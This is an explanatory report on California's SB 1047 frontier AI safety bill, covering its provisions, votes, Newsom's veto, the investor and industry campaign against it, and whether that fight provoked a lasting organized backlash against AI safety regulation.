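# Whether the SB 1047 fight provoked an organized backlash against AI safety regulation

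## What was SB 1047, and what would count as a backlash it provoked?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after technology companies and investors campaigned hard against it. Within a year, Congress had debated a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for up to ten years, and AI investors and executives had launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Some observers hold that the California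 fight caused these developments. Others trace the later opposition to attitudes older than the bill, or to events after it.

### What the bill would have required

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. Wiener's office responded to the veto with a California State Senate press release that included statements from the co-sponsors. Among them was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The bill therefore came at least partly from AI safety supporters, who favor rules mainly because they fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and its opponents knew this.

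SB 1047 would have applied to few companies. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on additional data, would have taken on the same duties if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could have revised the computing thresholds from 2027, but not the dollar minimums. Laws commonly use such thresholds to identify frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A startup that only built products on top of another company's model would have had no duties as a developer.

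The precautions concerned what the bill called critical harm, which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

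Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, which mattered for open models because anyone can download and modify their parameters. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for unreasonable risk and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An independent auditor had to check compliance every year from 1 January 2026, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

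The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the threshold, that is about $10 million and $30 million. Damages could be added to the penalty. How much new liability this created is debatable. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, point out that tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do no harm. In their view, the bill mostly clarified this duty, though it also gave the state wider power to act against companies that refused to test.

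The whistleblower provisions were broader than the bill's other rules, covering even warnings about models too small for those rules to apply. They barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing an employee who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that a company was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers who came forward.

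A clause near the end of SB 1047 said the act would not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law." Preemption means that a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. The clause only restated what the US Constitution already provides, but it points to the obvious way around any state AI law, which is for opponents who lose in Sacramento to ask Congress to override it.

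### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. Official documents confirm the most important floor votes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) prints the Assembly's 48 to 16 roll call. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the June hearing, also gives the Senate vote as 32 to 1.

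| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
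| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Until July, only one legislator in either house had voted against the bill. By the end of August, 25 had. Support in the Senate hardly changed between May and August, but recorded opposition there rose from one vote to nine. The bill did not get tougher over those months. Legislators amended it ten times in all, and Kohler and Klaus report that supporters thought the changes had largely addressed concerns about open models. Something other than the bill's text was changing legislators' minds, or at least making it more acceptable to vote no.

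In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, a short public letter, Governor Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Earlier in the letter, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

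He conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters, however. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California had no role in addressing national security risks. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress," provided it was based on empirical evidence. He also announced a new effort to develop AI guardrails, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working on it with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers and industry leaders.

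Opponents thus defeated the bill without settling whether states should write such rules, and a year later California and New York each enacted a frontier model law, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This complicates any claim that SB 1047 provoked a backlash. A company that disliked state rules had good reason to stay organized after Newsom's veto in September 2024, at least as much to fight the next bill as in response to SB 1047.

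### Three claims under one name

"Backlash" here means organized opposition to AI safety rules that outlasts the bill that prompted it. People who say SB 1047 provoked one may be making any of three claims, and each needs very different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the bill drew heavy opposition, which nobody disputes. Axios listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, with Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously in favor. Kohler and Klaus summarize the critics' case that the bill rested on alarmist fantasies, would hurt American competitiveness and the open models small developers depend on, and would intrude on federal responsibility for national security while inviting a tangle of overlapping state rules. The complaint about overlapping rules is also the standard argument for federal preemption. Bills often draw opposition, though, and most of it ends after the vote.

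A stronger claim is that the fight left behind a lasting organization, which could be a formal group, a circle of donors, a set of lobbyists with a shared brief, or a working alliance between firms that had not cooperated before. To count, it must have kept going after 29 September 2024, when there was no longer a bill to defeat.

The strongest claim is that without the fight, the moratorium and the super PACs would not have come, or would have come later or been weaker. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future is the main example on the side of light regulation. Public First, announced in November 2025, is a rival network that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. If the fight only made the moratorium and the super PACs come six months sooner,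 it was a modest cause.

The organizational claim could be true and the counterfactual one false if a network formed in 2024 but did only what another network would have formed to do in 2025. The counterfactual claim could also be true without the organizational one. Even if the fight left no organization, it might have changed what followed by showing investors that a large state's legislature could pass a frontier model bill with votes to spare.

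### What political science expects

Sociologists have studied this pattern for decades under the name of countermovements. Counter-mobilization is the broader term for opponents organizing in response to a group's success or the threat it poses. The standard account is a 1996 article by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. They define countermovements as networks of people and organizations that care about many of the same issues as the movement they oppose, make rival claims on the state, and compete for the attention of the press and public (quoted in Brulle and Aronczyk, *Environmental Countermovements*, 2019). They argue that countermovements are more likely to arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition.

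The theory developed from the study of mass movements, and neither side of the AI dispute had much of a mass following in 2024. This matters less than it might seem because, as Brulle and Aronczyk note, drawing on earlier work, countermovements typically represent economic interests under direct challenge, and elites often drive them. Investors and technology executives fit that description well.

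The best statistical evidence that rules provoke organized resistance comes from climate politics. Furuta and Bromley (2025), in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, tracked where organizations opposed to climate action appeared across 162 to 164 countries from 1990 to 2018. These organizations were more likely to appear in countries with more extensive environmental policies and institutions. Countries with higher oil revenues, emissions or industrial activity were no more likely to have them once the model included the other factors. Furuta and Bromley argue that government action raises costs for some groups and gives opponents a focused target. This fits the idea of a provoked backlash, but it applies imperfectly to SB 1047, because the study measured laws in force, treaties, ministries and environmental groups across whole countries, and SB 1047 never became law.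 If the pattern holds for AI, the growing stock of enacted state laws is a more likely trigger than one vetoed bill.

By contrast, Brulle and Aronczyk trace American climate opposition to networks that existed long before climate change was a political issue. These included the Wise Use movement, which grew out of western ranchers' and miners' anger at federal land laws and went from about 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. They also included corporate public relations and the conservative think tanks and foundations built up from the 1950s onward. Fear of climate policy intensified this opposition and gave it a new target, but most of its organizational base already existed. Someone who started the history with NASA scientist James Hansen's 1988 testimony to Congress would see a reaction to climate science and miss its earlier origins. A history of AI opposition that starts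 in February 2024 could easily make the same mistake.

Opposition can appear without lasting, and whether it lasts seems to depend in large part on money. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) compares twenty-six gun control groups with twenty-nine gun rights groups in the United States. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. These findings suggest that any hard fight should produce a burst of activity on both sides, so the activity in the summer of 2024 is weak evidence of what will remain two years later.

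### How to test the claims

The "signs of success" condition is a question about timing. If SB 1047 provoked a backlash, new organizations, hires and donations should cluster after the bill began to look likely to pass, in the summer of 2024, and should continue after the veto. It would count against this if groups with the same people and arguments existed before February 2024, or if a long quiet period ended only when another state's bill appeared. The presidential election came 37 days after the veto, so timing alone can't show whether the SB 1047 fight or the election prompted anything that began in the winter of 2024–25.

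The election also bears on the condition about political allies. Donald Trump's return to office and Republican control of Congress gave opponents of state AI rules allies in Washington whom they had lacked. This is perhaps the most serious rival explanation for the moratorium, because it explains why the push came in 2025 without reference to California. Other possible causes are the number of AI bills in other states, the fast-growing sums at stake in the industry, and the example of cryptocurrency investors, who spent heavily through super PACs in the 2024 elections. For the counterfactual claim to hold, the fight must explain something that these causes together do not, such as the timing, size or particular aim of what followed.

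SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm from very large models, so a backlash from the interests it threatened should target the people who write and promote frontier model laws. If the later money and lobbying targeted rules about hiring algorithms, deepfakes or children's chatbots just as heavily, the motive was probably a general dislike of state regulation, and SB 1047 was one of many irritants. The proposed moratorium's scope matters for the same reason, since blocking nearly all state AI laws goes much further than a reply to one bill needed to.

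Checking whether the same people and money appear in both the SB 1047 fight and later campaigns is the most direct test of the organizational claim, and the easiest to overrate. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so researchers can compare names. But few firms have both a large stake in AI and a habit of political spending, and a16z would probably join any fight over AI rules even if the one over SB 1047 had never happened. A repeated donor is therefore weaker evidence than staff, consultants or alliances that first came together over SB 1047 and then moved on to the next campaign.

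Participants' own explanations are also evidence, though of uneven quality. An investor who says SB 1047 prompted them to get involved in politics may be right, but also has something to gain by saying so, because the story could deter legislators from proposing similar bills. AI safety supporters who regret the bill, or who want to defend it, have their own reasons to exaggerate or downplay its effects. Statements from 2024 deserve more weight than recollections from 2026 because they were made before anyone had to explain the backlash, and a donor's account is most persuasive when it matches the dates of their donations.

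## Who fought SB 1047 in 2024, and how well were they organized?

For its first three months, SB 1047 faced the usual opponents of technology bills in Sacramento. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, warned the California Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter of 11 March that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation (*CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, 2024). For the hearing on 2 April, committee staff listed nine opponents and 41 supporters. All nine opponents were trade or business associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, and none was an AI developer, venture capital firm or startup. The supporters, who later looked outnumbered, were mostly AI safety organizations and small AI companies.

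### The mobilization of June

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), which introduced an a16z podcast episode on 6 June, noted that the bill had drawn little attention before that vote. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited transcript published on 19 June, Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, described startups, founders and investors as "blindsided."

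The industry's professional lobbyists knew about SB 1047 early. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Wiener said his office had started listening to the tech community in the fall of 2023, months before he introduced the bill, and the trade associations had been writing letters since March. But most founders and investors had nobody watching the state legislature, and the bill gave them little warning because it had cleared three committees without a vote against it.

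Midha asked listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly members and post about it online. If it passed, he expected other states to copy it, "and then this will be a national battle." He and Harris had already called SB 1047 the tip of the iceberg, with more than 600 AI bills under consideration around the country. This complicates the claim that SB 1047 provoked the backlash, because a firm that counted 600 bills in June 2024 might well have kept fighting state rules whatever happened to this one. But SB 1047 may also have prompted the firm to start counting them.

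Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that invests in very young companies, rallied startups against the bill with an open letter. More than 130 founders signed it by The Markup's count, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported signatures from over 140 companies. Luther Lowe, who represents the accelerator in Washington, organized the pressure campaign in California. Nichole Rocha, a tech policy advocate who followed the bill closely, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that big companies often fight bills but that the startup community joining them was different. "It's the first time I've seen it in my career," she said.

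Meta, Google and Microsoft also sent letters to lawmakers. In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer told Wiener that the bill would discourage the company from releasing open models such as Llama. On 1 July, Wiener published a reply to a16z and Y Combinator that accused them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements." A few days later, he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is."

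### August, and the turn to the governor

In August, established institutions joined the campaign against the bill. a16z (2024) sent Wiener a formal letter on 2 August. On 6 August the NVCA (2024), the national association of venture capital investors, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee and later voted for the bill on the floor. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) publicized a statement by researchers who called the bill's public benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical."

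On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill in a letter organized by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. They complained that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting harms such as deepfakes (Roll Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, came out against the bill a day later. According to The American Prospect, this was apparently the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. Pelosi may also have had a local motive. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) mentioned a Politico report that Wiener had been considering a run for her House seat, possibly against her daughter.

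Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who wrote the Prospect article and sympathized with the bill, also added up career donations to Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three signatories who represent parts of Silicon Valley. Counting only each member's top twenty contributors, he found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. These career totals reflect ties much older than SB 1047, and those ties let the campaign reach members of Congress quickly.

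OpenAI (2024) declared its opposition on 21 August in a letter to Wiener that stressed its support for federal regulation. On 27 August, a day before the Assembly voted, eight groups appealed to the governor in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), evidently expecting the bill to pass the legislature. They included Chamber of Progress, the lobby group NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and R Street itself, a free-market think tank.

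The coalition letter repeats, almost word for word, a passage on the California economy from the letter Chamber of Progress had sent in March, down to its praise for the state's "entrepreneurial zeal." Chamber of Progress, the bill's oldest organized opponent, therefore supplied at least part of the text. Opponents also cited one another. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill in an op-ed, Pelosi cited Li and the eight members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the members. *Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote against a16z's campaign, traces this chain and adds that a16z had invested in Li's new company, an investment her op-ed did not disclose. The repeated passage is better evidence of coordination than the citations are, because people who agree can cite each other without a common plan.

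The opponents' objections to the bill were fairly consistent from June onward:

- Midha and the coalition wanted lawmakers to punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating the models.
- Open source developers feared liability for what strangers did with modified copies of their software.
- Midha expected falling computing costs to bring small firms under a threshold meant for giants.
- Other critics found the safety standards too vague to follow.
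- OpenAI wanted Congress to act, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and predicted that companies would leave California.

Some of the campaign's claims were wrong. Midha said developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for hazardous purposes, but the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Y Combinator wrote in its letter that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but the criminal penalty was for lying to the state, and Wiener replaced it with a civil penalty in August.

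### Counting the opponents

In October, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 159 opponents and 43 supporters in its last analysis of the bill. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* had earlier reported more than 150 opponents, outnumbering supporters by over three to one. The increase from nine opponents to 159 in six months is the clearest sign that the fight mobilized people. The list of supporters grew only from 41 to 43, and one of the two additions, the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce, also appears among the opponents.

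About 135 of the 159 listed opponents were companies, nearly all of them small startups. That is close to the number of signatures on Y Combinator's letter, so Y Combinator probably brought in most of the names. The list also omits a16z, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all opposed the bill in writing, so it reflects Y Combinator's reach better than the opposition's strength.

Between April and October, national free-market groups with no particular stake in California joined the trade associations in opposing the bill. They included the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Abundance Institute and ALEC Action, the advocacy arm of an organization that writes model bills for state legislators. These groups may matter more for what came later, because groups of this kind work on policy in many states at once.

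### Lobbyists and money

Several opponents hired lobbyists in Sacramento for the first time. The Prospect reported that Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. The magazine also cited a Fast Company report that a16z had hired Jason Kinney, a friend of the governor, to press for a veto. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, though the company was also lobbying on other AI bills.

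Almost none of these organizations were new to politics. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI had one firm lobbying Congress from October 2023 and a second from November, before SB 1047 existed. Y Combinator had hired Lowe in 2023. The startups were the newcomers, and most of them took part only by signing a letter.

State filings reveal little about how much companies spent lobbying on SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) found that Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. But $9.75 million of it went to two associations that ran advertisements against bills to make platforms pay for news. The remaining $950,000 or so covered more than 30 bills, and Google's filing does not break the figure down. Amazon spent more than $918,000 and Meta nearly $366,000 in the same quarter, on all subjects. Wiener said of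 Google's lobbying on his bill, "It was not a tidal wave of activity," and added that the company had fought it mostly online and on social media.

Federal lobbying figures don't show that SB 1047 led the industry to spend more, either. Axios reported in October that a16z's federal lobbying spending fell from $660,000 in the second quarter of 2024 to $450,000 in the third, when the fight in California peaked. OpenAI's fell from $460,000 to $430,000. Most of the campaign consisted of letters, podcasts, op-eds and access to the governor, which cost little.

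Another California bill that year helps in judging how effective the campaign was. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on discrimination by AI systems drew lobbying from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and opposition from nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer and the insurer Blue Shield of California. It attracted far less publicity, and Bauer-Kahan shelved it after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. SB 1047's opponents were much louder but lost every vote, and they won only because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He had already warned in May that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by overregulating AI, and it is uncertain how far the campaign changed his mind.

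### The rival polls

Both sides commissioned surveys. Lovely collected the results in the Prospect.

| Who commissioned the poll | When in 2024 | Support for SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor | May | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute | July | 59% |
| AI Policy Institute | Early August | 65% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 28% |
| AI Policy Institute | Late August | 70% |

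In the Chamber's poll of over 1,000 Californians, 46 percent opposed the bill and 26 percent were neutral. The question included the claims that the bill would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats," and that some people expected companies to leave. It included no benefits. The agency claim was fair, since the bill still included a new Frontier Model Division at the time. The startup claim was misleading, because the bill's duties began at $100 million in training costs. Wiener called the survey a push poll, meaning one designed to sway respondents.

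The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, worded its question more favorably to the bill. It described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. That description was closer to the bill's text, but the institute's opening question included no argument against the bill. A Democratic strategist with no role in the fight told Lovely that the institute had at least tried to present both sides in its survey, and called the Chamber's question "really badly biased."

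The gap between 28 and 77 percent is too wide to reflect opinion moving over one summer, particularly when polls from the same month differ by some 40 points. Few respondents can have had a view of SB 1047 before an interviewer described it to them, so the surveys mostly measured reactions to the descriptions. They do suggest that the opposition was not a popular movement, since even a hostile question did not produce a majority against the bill. The Chamber used its poll to get a headline number into Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, and did not publish the full results until later that day.

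### How the companies split

AI developers never formed a single bloc. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that regulation of this kind was premature. By August the company was offering to support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. He made many of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," though he remained wary of broad enforcement and heavy reporting duties. Fortune (2024) noted that the letter did not explicitly endorse the bill.

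Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, endorsed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision a "tough call." More than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also backed it, some of them against their employers' position. The opponents did not reject every AI bill, and OpenAI and Microsoft supported a separate California measure to label AI-generated content. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the enforceable safety duties that SB 1047 would have placed on developers.

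The split among AI companies limits how far the opposition to SB 1047 can be called an industry backlash. Two leading developers had accepted the bill by the end, and its most energetic opponents, a16z and Y Combinator, did not build frontier models. Their interest came through the companies they had invested in, which for both included OpenAI.

### Did the bill wake people up?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, told Goldman in July that he had not expected opponents to mount such a massive counter-offensive. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had activated a network of AI companies. The outlet reported that the clash had "activated the venture capital industry."

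Brian Chau, an opponent of the bill, agreed. His newsletter, From the New World, quoted his own Reason article, which argued that AI safety supporters gained early influence because almost nobody else was talking to lawmakers. Until SB 1047 appeared, he wrote, most researchers and companies "had little reason to engage in legislative outreach." Chau had reason to present the opposition as a spontaneous response by experts, and he was wrong about Washington. The same post quotes an essay from the online magazine Pirate Wires describing Senate forums on AI that began in the fall of 2023 and drew more than 150 participants, including startups, venture capitalists and big technology companies. His claim is much more accurate for Sacramento, where the opponents listed in April were all trade and business associations.

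Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and helped write the bill, told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably have opposed it "irrespective of its content." If he was right, the bill revealed existing hostility, and a milder bill would have met much the same resistance. Wiener's amendments are a rough test of this. They won over Anthropic, which had specific complaints, but a16z and Y Combinator did not change their positions. The eight groups that asked for a veto called the changes good-faith efforts but said no amendment could fix a bill that regulated model development instead of misuse.

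### What remained in October 2024

After the veto, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for siding with "economic growth, and freedom to compute." The campaign left the bill's opponents with contacts and arguments they could reuse. Y Combinator now knew which founders would sign a political letter. a16z and Y Combinator had worked on the same side as the trade associations and the free-market think tanks, and had found eight Democrats in Congress willing to oppose a Democratic state senator. The opponents had also tested arguments about patchworks of state laws, small companies and misuse that would apply to almost any state's frontier model bill.

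The bill's opponents had less permanent organization. Lowe's job predated the bill, and a16z had hired Kinney only to win the veto. The eight groups signed the veto letter under their own names. The letter did not name their coalition or state any purpose beyond stopping SB 1047. The campaign had produced no political committee, new association or common fund. Martin Casado, an a16z partner and one of the bill's loudest critics, told Fortune in December that he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead in the debate over regulation.

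a16z and Y Combinator were allied again in August 2025, ten months after the veto. Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that both were backing a lobbying blitz against New York's frontier model bill. They were again asking a Democratic governor for a veto.

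## Were the opposition and the "doomer" label older than the bill?

Marc Andreessen, an investor who co-founded the firm a16z, was already attacking "doomers" eight months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The word is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on a16z's website on 6 June 2023, he borrowed an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while "bootleggers" profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen cast people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists, and chief executives who would gain from rules that shut out startups and open source developers as the bootleggers. He added that many safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers were also bootleggers because they "are paid to be doomers."

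The word "doomer" was already in use when Andreessen wrote his essay, which links to a post on Pessimists Archive, a site that collects past panics about technology, calling the mathematician Norbert Wiener the original AI doomer. Andreessen also argued against the fear of extinction directly, writing that AI is mathematics and code with no goals of its own and that nobody had proposed a test that could prove the fear wrong. But he used the label broadly from the start, calling extinction the "first and original" doomer risk in a list that went on to social harm, lost jobs, inequality and misuse. A day later, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) applied it to people worried about hate speech and misinformation.

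Andreessen told the Stratechery podcast that he had been provoked by a "hysterical freakout" that had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he could not let the demands for regulation continue (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI the month before. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published that October, Andreessen listed "existential risk" beside "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign." He also called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder."

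In November, OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. Fortune (2023) described a conflict between "accelerationists" and "doomers," and Andreessen posted "E/acc!" The term is short for effective accelerationism, the belief that people should speed up technological progress. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members consider preventing AI catastrophe a priority.

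On 14 December 2023, eight weeks before SB 1047 was introduced, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would fund political candidates for the first time. He described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" and said it would oppose candidates who wanted to "choke off important technologies." He also said the government should make AI obey existing law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D." Opposition to that kind of regulation became the main objection to SB 1047, which included a computing threshold measured in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations.

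This is strong evidence that SB 1047 did not create the opposition. The people, the arguments and the intention to spend money on elections all came before the bill, and the statements date from 2023, before there was a backlash to explain. But Andreessen complained about Washington and Brussels, and Horowitz about governments around the world, and neither mentioned American states. Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World called the bill's progress "the first protracted media fight around an actual piece of legislation." Before 2024, the quarrel was mostly about essays, open letters and federal proposals.

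### How a16z tells the story

In September 2025, Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, described the history of the firm's AI policy work in the podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. "Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups. They talked for nearly an hour, and neither mentioned SB 1047.

McCune said the conversation began for the firm in early 2023 and took off that fall, when chief executives told the Senate both that they wanted regulation and that AI might kill everyone. He said this "spooked Capitol Hill" and led to President Biden's executive order on AI, which prompted many of the "bad bills" in the states. He attributed the alarm to ten years of well-funded work by effective altruists, who had influenced think tanks and nonprofits in Washington and the state capitals. He and Perault had jobs, he said, "because we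 are playing catch up."

McCune also described a meeting he attended with Andreessen, Horowitz and senior Biden administration officials. By his account, powerful people there expected that only two or three companies could compete in AI, and wanted to control them so tightly that they would become something like an arm of the government. He called this the most alarming thing the firm had heard, on top of the administration's hostility to cryptocurrency. He said the meeting and that hostility together led the firm to build its policy team and hire Perault.

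The dates in McCune's account are imprecise, since Altman's best-known testimony came in May 2023, before Andreessen's first essay. In September, technology executives met senators at a forum that was closed to the press and public. At least some of the frightening testimony that fall came from elsewhere. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, testified to a Senate panel in September about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul."

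The link from the executive order to state bills is easier to confirm, at least for SB 1047. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Wiener's bill adopted. Horowitz complained about regulating FLOPs about six weeks after the order, probably in response to it. If so, the order helped to produce both SB 1047 and the opposition to it, and some of the apparent reaction to the bill was actually to the order.

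Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that the meeting took place that May and helped persuade him to back Donald Trump. The California Senate passed SB 1047 the same month, so the timing fits either the meeting or the bill as a cause. McCune supports Andreessen and Horowitz's account, but all three have the same interest in it. Fortune (2024) reported that when the two founders explained their support for Trump in July 2024, they gave taxes, AI and crypto as their main reasons.

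a16z was learning to use election money during the SB 1047 fight, but its early political spending was more about crypto than AI. By July 2024, the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees, according to *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024). Most of it went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter of California and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York.

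### What the firm's silence shows

McCune and Perault had reasons to leave SB 1047 out. A firm that had just helped defeat a bill in the country's largest state would not look much like an underdog with "one hand behind our back," as Perault put it. McCune was also speaking shortly after a16z announced its donation to Leading the Future, and a story about a rich opponent with a ten-year head start makes that donation look defensive. Because the speakers chose which events to mention, their account shows how the firm wants lawmakers and founders to see it, but not which events influenced it most.

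a16z was campaigning hard against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, but the political program its founders published that summer did not mention California. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) appeared on 5 July, four days after Wiener publicly accused the firm of inaccurate statements. It called bad government policy "the #1 threat" to startups, accused federal agencies of attacking blockchain companies and preparing to do the same to AI, and condemned a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. The firm's silence about the bill in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the bill did not matter.

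Other remarks in the podcast are more informative because they were made in passing. McCune said that a patchwork of fifty state laws had been the firm's biggest fight "over the last year and a half or so," which puts the start around March 2024. SB 1047 had been introduced a month earlier, and Colorado's legislature was about to take up a bill on discrimination by AI systems. The firm did not mention states among its grievances in 2023, but by 2025 they were its main one. SB 1047 probably contributed to that change, along with Colorado's law and the hundreds of other state bills.

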